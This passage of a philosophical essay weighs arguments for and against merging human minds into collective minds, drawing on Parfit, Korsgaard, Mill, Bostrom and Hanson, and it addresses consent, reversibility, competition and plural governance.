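Danaher and Petersen begin by arguing from moral history that people should be open to the possibility that their present values are wrong, including the belief that individuals matter most. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have approved of slavery, colonialism and legal torture, and thought that women should not have the legal rights of men. Very few people openly defend these views now. The belief that individuals matter most is itself fairly recent and local. It developed slowly in European philosophy over several centuries, but the early Greeks put the family and the state first, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self in the Western sense.

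However, the changes on their list mostly gave more protection to individuals whom others had used or ignored. The same history could be evidence that moral progress consists of caring more about individuals. Danaher and Petersen accept that openness needs some standards, since otherwise any way of life would be as good as any other, so they judge merging by what most moral traditions already value.

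The philosopher Tim Christie doubted that anyone could make this judgment. In *Natural Separateness* (2009), he imagined a Borg-like species whose members share experiences, and asked which human moral norms would have to change. He found the differences so large that he could hardly imagine such a morality. Danaher and Petersen answer that people could approach it gradually. For example, a button on the skull might let someone silently ask her husband to help her leave a party. A later device might let a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. Each step could appeal to values people already had.

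But a series of appealing steps can end somewhere nobody would have chosen at the start, particularly if each step changes the values people use to judge the next. Moving gradually protects people from this only if they can also reverse the steps they have taken.

### Intimacy, achievement, impartiality and meaning

Most people consider closeness to others part of a good life, but even lovers can't experience each other's thoughts. Danaher and Petersen think shared experience would remove this barrier. One objection is that intimacy needs two people. They reply that a partial merger would leave both people in place, and that wanting closeness doesn't rule out a complete one. The first reply is convincing, but the second is not, because someone who wants another person to know her wants that person to exist, and a complete merger would leave a single mind that knows itself thoroughly but has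 no company. The Hogan twins, who seem to share sensations and moods but still disagree about ketchup, are closer to what lovers want than the Borg are.

Danaher and Petersen also value merging for what it might achieve. People already depend on groups for almost everything, and some scientific papers contain more than any one of their authors understands. If discoveries keep getting harder, societies may need much more rational unity just to maintain their present wealth. They sensibly argue that an achievement can be valuable even if no individual can take credit for it, since finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. But this argument depends on merged minds finding the cure sooner than separate minds that communicate well, and the experiments on groups give no general support for that.

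Danaher and Petersen's argument from impartiality is more ambitious. Morality requires people not to favour themselves, and the boundary between one person and another makes this difficult. In the Abhidharma tradition of Buddhism, attachment to the self leads to greed, pride and jealousy. Danaher and Petersen suggest that without separate selves, people could achieve a perfect form of altruism. They concede that a sense of individuality also supports virtues such as responsibility, courage and charity.

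A merged mind that looks after its units is only looking after itself. Altruism concerns how a mind treats others, and merging could make that worse. Shulman's superorganisms would be selfless towards their own members but readier than individuals to start a devastating war. *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, a Hastings Center essay by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, points out that the friendly hive of *Pluribus* has ended war and racism and hates to harm even outsiders. Yet it doesn't care whether any particular member survives as long as the colony does. The scriptwriters chose to make the hive kind to outsiders, and merging alone would not guarantee that.

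The last of the four goods is meaning. Philosophers usually say that a life has meaning because the person finds it satisfying, because it produces something of real value, or both. Danaher and Petersen follow the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan in arguing that a collective could meet any of these conditions. Robert Nozick proposed that people find meaning by going beyond their own limits, especially by becoming part of a larger whole, and joining a collective mind would do this literally. Joining one might also be a practical way to live longer, since companies often outlive their founders.

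But the founder of an old company is still dead, so the comparison is comforting only if enough of a person would continue inside the collective. That depends on what counts as survival.

### Parfit on survival

Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* considers the case that divided philosophers in the 2009 survey, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Parfit thought both sides overestimate what is at stake. In his view, a person's existence consists only of a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or other deep fact in addition. He argued that *Relation R*, the continuity of memories, intentions and character, is what people have reason to care about. The traveller has this relation to the replica, so Parfit held that being destroyed and copied is "about as good as ordinary survival".

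Parfit (1993) restated his argument that identity is not what matters. Suppose surgeons move each half of your brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. If only one operation had worked, you would have survived. Your relation to that patient is just as good if the other operation works too, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. But one person can't be identical to two people, so something other than identity must make the outcome acceptable.

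Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise a case from Parfit's 1971 article *Personal Identity*, in which two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. That person can have both sets of memories, but can't be both an optimist and a pessimist, or intend both to go shopping and not to go. Some traits and intentions must therefore disappear, and how many depends on how different the two people were.

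On Parfit's account, merging looks much less like death when the minds are few or similar, but a newcomer to an enormous collective would find little reassurance in it. Two emulation copies that had been apart for an hour would lose almost nothing by merging. A pessimist who merged with an optimist might lose half of what made her distinctive. Someone who joined a billion strangers might keep her memories in a shared store, but if the character of the whole were anything like an average, hers would make up a billionth of it.

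One critic found the merger of two people hard to imagine. Parfit (1987) agreed with some objections to bizarre examples, but said he used such examples to reveal what people believe about themselves. The examples don't show what merging would be like.

Parfit found his conclusion liberating. He had felt as if he were trapped in a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and after changing his mind he wrote, "I now live in the open air." He also thought that if the differences between people are shallow, then who receives a benefit matters less morally, and how much good there is in total matters more.

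Many philosophers object that this ignores the *separateness of persons*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains, weighing losses against gains within one life affects only one person, but weighing them across lives affects several. A person can accept an hour's pain at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache. Hurting her to spare someone else a toothache is different, because she gets nothing in return. Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020) argues that even if Parfit is right about survival, this conclusion about morality does not follow.

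A collective mind would make such trades all the time, so it matters whether its units share experiences or only goals. If they share experiences, whoever feels the pain also feels the benefit, like a patient at the dentist. If they share only goals, one being suffers so that others can gain, even if she fully supports the plan. Phenomenological unity therefore matters more here than rational unity, but it is also much harder to detect, as the dispute over split-brain patients shows.

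### Why one body needs one agent

In a well-known reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) argues on practical rather than metaphysical grounds that people have to regard themselves as unified, because they have to act and each has only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and sent your limbs conflicting signals, your body would try to do two things at once and achieve neither, so the halves would have to settle their differences. She adds that people deliberate as if something above their desires chose between them, instead of waiting to see which desire wins.

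The same need extends over time. Careers and friendships take years, so whoever occupies your body today needs the cooperation of whoever occupies it next year. In Korsgaard's view, you are one person because you have one life to lead, rather than the other way around.

Christie reached a similar conclusion from biology. He agreed with Parfit that the separateness of people is not a deep metaphysical fact. But he argued that humans are still separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive, and that human morality developed to suit separate creatures. A species whose members were not naturally separate could reasonably have a different morality.

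Danaher and Petersen answer that both arguments depend on present technology, and both philosophers admit this. Korsgaard accepts that agents come in different sizes. Citizens become a state by adopting ways to settle conflicts and make decisions, and two people who communicate well enough can become a single agent for a particular activity. With different technology, she writes, the human body might not be the basic kind of agent. But she considers this "neither here nor there", because any creature that acts will need unity of some kind. Her argument therefore gives people no reason either to avoid merging or to want it. A collective with one plan and one way of making decisions would apparently be a person by her standards.

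Danaher and Petersen also mention people who seem to manage without a strong sense of self. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes himself as a succession of short-lived selves with little connection between them. But his example concerns unity over time. Even if he feels cut off from the man he was ten years ago, he doesn't therefore feel his neighbour's pain. A merger would remove the separation between people alive at the same time, and Christie thinks morality rests on that separation.

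They finally suggest that merging might preserve individualism by creating one very large individual, and that the values people attach to individuals would transfer to it. This could work for freedom or self-expression, but friendship, fairness and forgiveness need somebody else, so they could survive only if there were more than one collective mind.

### The example of communist states

Critics of merging can point to communist governments, which put the group above the individual, sacrificed millions of people, mismanaged their economies and stifled innovation. Danaher and Petersen reply that communists wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal, not to create a single mind. They add that earlier attempts at unity may have failed because people could not stop being separate, an obstacle that technology might remove.

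They are right about what communists wanted. The appeal to technology is much less persuasive, because the supporters of any failed project can say that conditions were not yet right. It also overlooks that communism went wrong partly because a few people claimed to speak for everyone and nobody could safely contradict them. A complete merger might leave no rulers and no ruled, but in a gradual transition of the kind Danaher and Petersen describe, somebody would control the links between minds and could decide whose wishes counted as the group's. Long before the merger was complete, anyone who wanted to avoid repeating this history would have to ask who ran the network.

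Danaher and Petersen consider coercion one of the main causes of suffering under such regimes, so they insist that nobody should merge without agreeing to it.

### Consent and the right to leave

Danaher and Petersen defend requiring consent to merge, though this may seem odd when the people consenting are about to stop being individuals. They argue that people now live in a world that values individuals, so anyone who wants to change that world should follow its rules at least until the change is well advanced.

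Another worry is that agreeing to merge resembles selling oneself into slavery, which nobody can validly do. One reply is that slavery is terrible partly because a slave keeps her sense of self but loses her freedom. Someone who kept enough individuality after merging could also keep the right to withdraw. If merging dissolved her completely, a better comparison would be voluntary euthanasia, and anyone who thinks a person can rationally agree to die should accept that she can agree to merge. Merging might be easier to justify, since parts of her mind would carry on.

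This comparison sets a demanding standard. Countries that allow assisted dying generally require the person to understand the decision and make it without pressure, and most also require serious illness or suffering. A healthy person could not know what merging was like before she tried it, and members could not advise her independently, because the merger had shaped their opinions. She would also be under pressure if separate workers could no longer pay their rent. In Danaher and Petersen's story, the polite collective visits a world where people apparently lose nothing by refusing.

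The value of a right to leave a merged mind depends on whether a unit still has wishes of her own. If she does, she can use it as people use the right to leave a job or a marriage.

If she no longer has separate wishes, but others could still identify her memories and character, somebody else would have to carry out the wishes she recorded before merging. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus similarly orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he hears the Sirens and begs to be released. But the earlier person doesn't obviously have authority over the later mind, which might regard separating her as an injury, much as people would regard losing part of their brain.

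A member can't use a right to leave if nothing of her remains that anyone could identify. The collective could release a body or a program, but the person who came out would be new. No collective can therefore offer both a complete merger and a real right to leave. Danaher and Petersen advise people to try moderate forms of merging before anything irreversible. This is good advice, but it would protect later members only if the collective kept the moderate forms available.

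### The value of many ways of life

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains a classic argument for variety in how people live. Mill wrote that as long as people are imperfect, there should be "different experiments of living", so that anyone who wants to can test the worth of a way of life in practice, provided they do not injure others. He also thought that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well, even if someone else could have chosen better.

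Such experiments can change people's idea of success, because those who try a new way of living may find that they want something they had not expected. People searching for a better medicine or machine usually agree beforehand on what counts as success. A collective could order some of its units to live differently, but it would judge the results by the values it already had, unless it let those units change those values.

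In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed that people who have experienced two pleasures are the best judges of which is better. By this test, the best judges of merging would be people who had merged and then separated again, which is possible only if mergers are reversible.

Those witnesses are useful because we are uncertain about what is valuable. Suppose separate life is worth 1, and merged life has a 60% chance of being worth 2 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, perhaps because a merged mind isn't conscious.

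| Choice | If merged life is better | If merged life is worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone merges permanently | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Half merge permanently | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| A few try it, and the rest choose once they know | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Merging everyone is better than merging nobody, but learning first is better than either as long as the delay lowers the value of the outcome by less than 0.4. Variety helps less without learning. If half the population merges and nobody learns from it, the average outcome is worse than if everyone merges, although the worst outcome is less bad. The argument from uncertainty therefore depends on somebody being able to find out whether merging is a loss. If outsiders could never tell whether a merged mind was conscious, the people waiting might not learn what they most needed to know.

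The worst mistake would be to fix one set of values for ever. If Europeans had formed a collective mind in 1780, with the average values of its members and the power to prevent any threat to itself, it might well have made slavery permanent. Danaher and Petersen's own appeal to moral history is therefore a reason to oppose a merger that would be both universal and irreversible. Shulman's superorganisms would treat changes in their values as drift and correct them by returning to a saved template, but some of those changes might be moral progress.

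A defender of merging could answer that slavery lasted for thousands of years in a world of separate minds, and that a collective whose members felt each other's pain might have abolished it at once. This is plausible if the slaves had been members, but a collective that excluded them would have had no more reason to care about them than slave owners did, and would have contained fewer independent critics.

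### What competition can destroy

A world of many independent minds has its own danger. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that free competition might gradually eliminate what makes life worth living, even if technology kept improving. In his argument, beings who spend everything on survival and reproduction would outgrow those who spend resources on what they value.

Bostrom described two ways this might happen. In one, uploaded minds outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because the modules are more efficient, until no conscious being is left in a society that still works extremely well. In the other, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, without humour, love, art or play. Humans enjoy these things partly because they helped our ancestors to survive or attract mates, and Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would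 remain useful. He thought that only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution.

Both scenarios assume that competition is severe enough to make even small luxuries a disadvantage, but a lineage with large savings or secure land could keep them for a very long time. Merging alone would not solve the problem either. If there were several rival collectives, they would be under the same pressure to cut whatever did not help them grow, which might include the consciousness of their units.

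In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how settlers spreading between the stars might compete. He assumed that settlers have varied values, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. In his model, a colony grows and launches small ships called seeds, many of which are lost on the way.

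He found that at the front of the expansion, only one seed from each colony survives, on average, to start another. Suppose, for example, that a new colony can launch one seed, that this number doubles every ten years, and that one seed in 128 survives the journey. A colony that waits 100 years launches 1,024 seeds, of which eight survive. A colony that waits 70 years launches 128, of which one survives. The settlers who leave earlier still replace themselves, and they gain 30 years on every journey. After enough journeys, the only settlers at the front are those who stay at each star just long enough to replace themselves.

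Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers who fall behind have inherited their ancestors' values, so they hurry to catch up instead of building stable, long-lasting civilisations. Hanson meant the model mainly to help explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and it does not show that these settlers would be unhappy. He acknowledged that he had not properly modelled coordination between colonies, or slower waves of settlers who wanted something else.

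Those slower settlers might do quite well. Suppose two civilisations start ten light years apart, and one spreads 1% faster because it puts no resources into its members' quality of life. If ships can fly past each other's territory and the first to reach a star keeps it, the slower civilisation gets a region about 1,000 light years across. At the density of stars near the Sun, that region would contain about two million stars. That is plenty of room for good lives, but only about 0.002% of a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

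The slower civilisation could also do much better by launching its ships first and spending on its members' lives afterwards. Its settlers would then need to remember why they were expanding. Hanson's model gives some reason to fear they would forget, because settlers who kept postponing the good life would always reach the next star first.

### Many minds under shared limits

Hanson later argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the future depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A plural order would let them coordinate without merging. Its members could live as they liked, alone or in collectives, but would all accept rules such as limits on copying, a ban on forced merging, and agreed claims to new stars.

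Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broad enough to include this. He suggested that a singleton could be a world government, but could also result from a single moral code that enforced itself, for example by requiring its followers to treat each other better than anyone else. Suppose that breaking the limit on copying raises a lineage's income by 5%, and that the lineage gets half its income from trade. If a tenth of its trading partners follow the code and refuse to deal with it, the lineage loses the whole gain, and if more than a tenth do, it ends up with less income than if it had kept to the limit.

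By the same calculation, the code would fail at the frontier, where settlers trade with nobody and so have nothing to lose by breaking it. Hanson also pointed out how hard it would be to enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The members would have to agree on limits before the first ships left, while everyone still lived around one star, and make sure that the settlers would keep to them. Shulman's inspection teams might check digital settlers before departure, but nobody could check their descendants.

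Shared limits could also become the permanent values that critics of a single collective fear. Rules that govern only how minds treat each other leave far more open than rules about how to live, but they are not neutral. Someone who believes that every happy life makes the world better would see a limit on copying as a serious wrong. The members could keep the rules open to change, but then a lineage that wanted unlimited copying could vote for it. If every copy had a vote, even a small increase in copying would make the next vote easier to win. At least some of the rules would therefore have to be hard to change.

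A plural order could escape the worst of both dangers while its members remained within reach of one another, but it would still have to settle some questions of value more or less permanently, and it would have much less control over distant stars. It would also have to decide how to count a collective mind. If a billion units shared one vote, each would lose nearly all her influence by joining, but if they had a billion votes, the collective could outvote everyone who had stayed separate. Federations of large and small states have the same problem, and some compromise with two chambers, one with seats allotted by population and one in which every state has an equal say.
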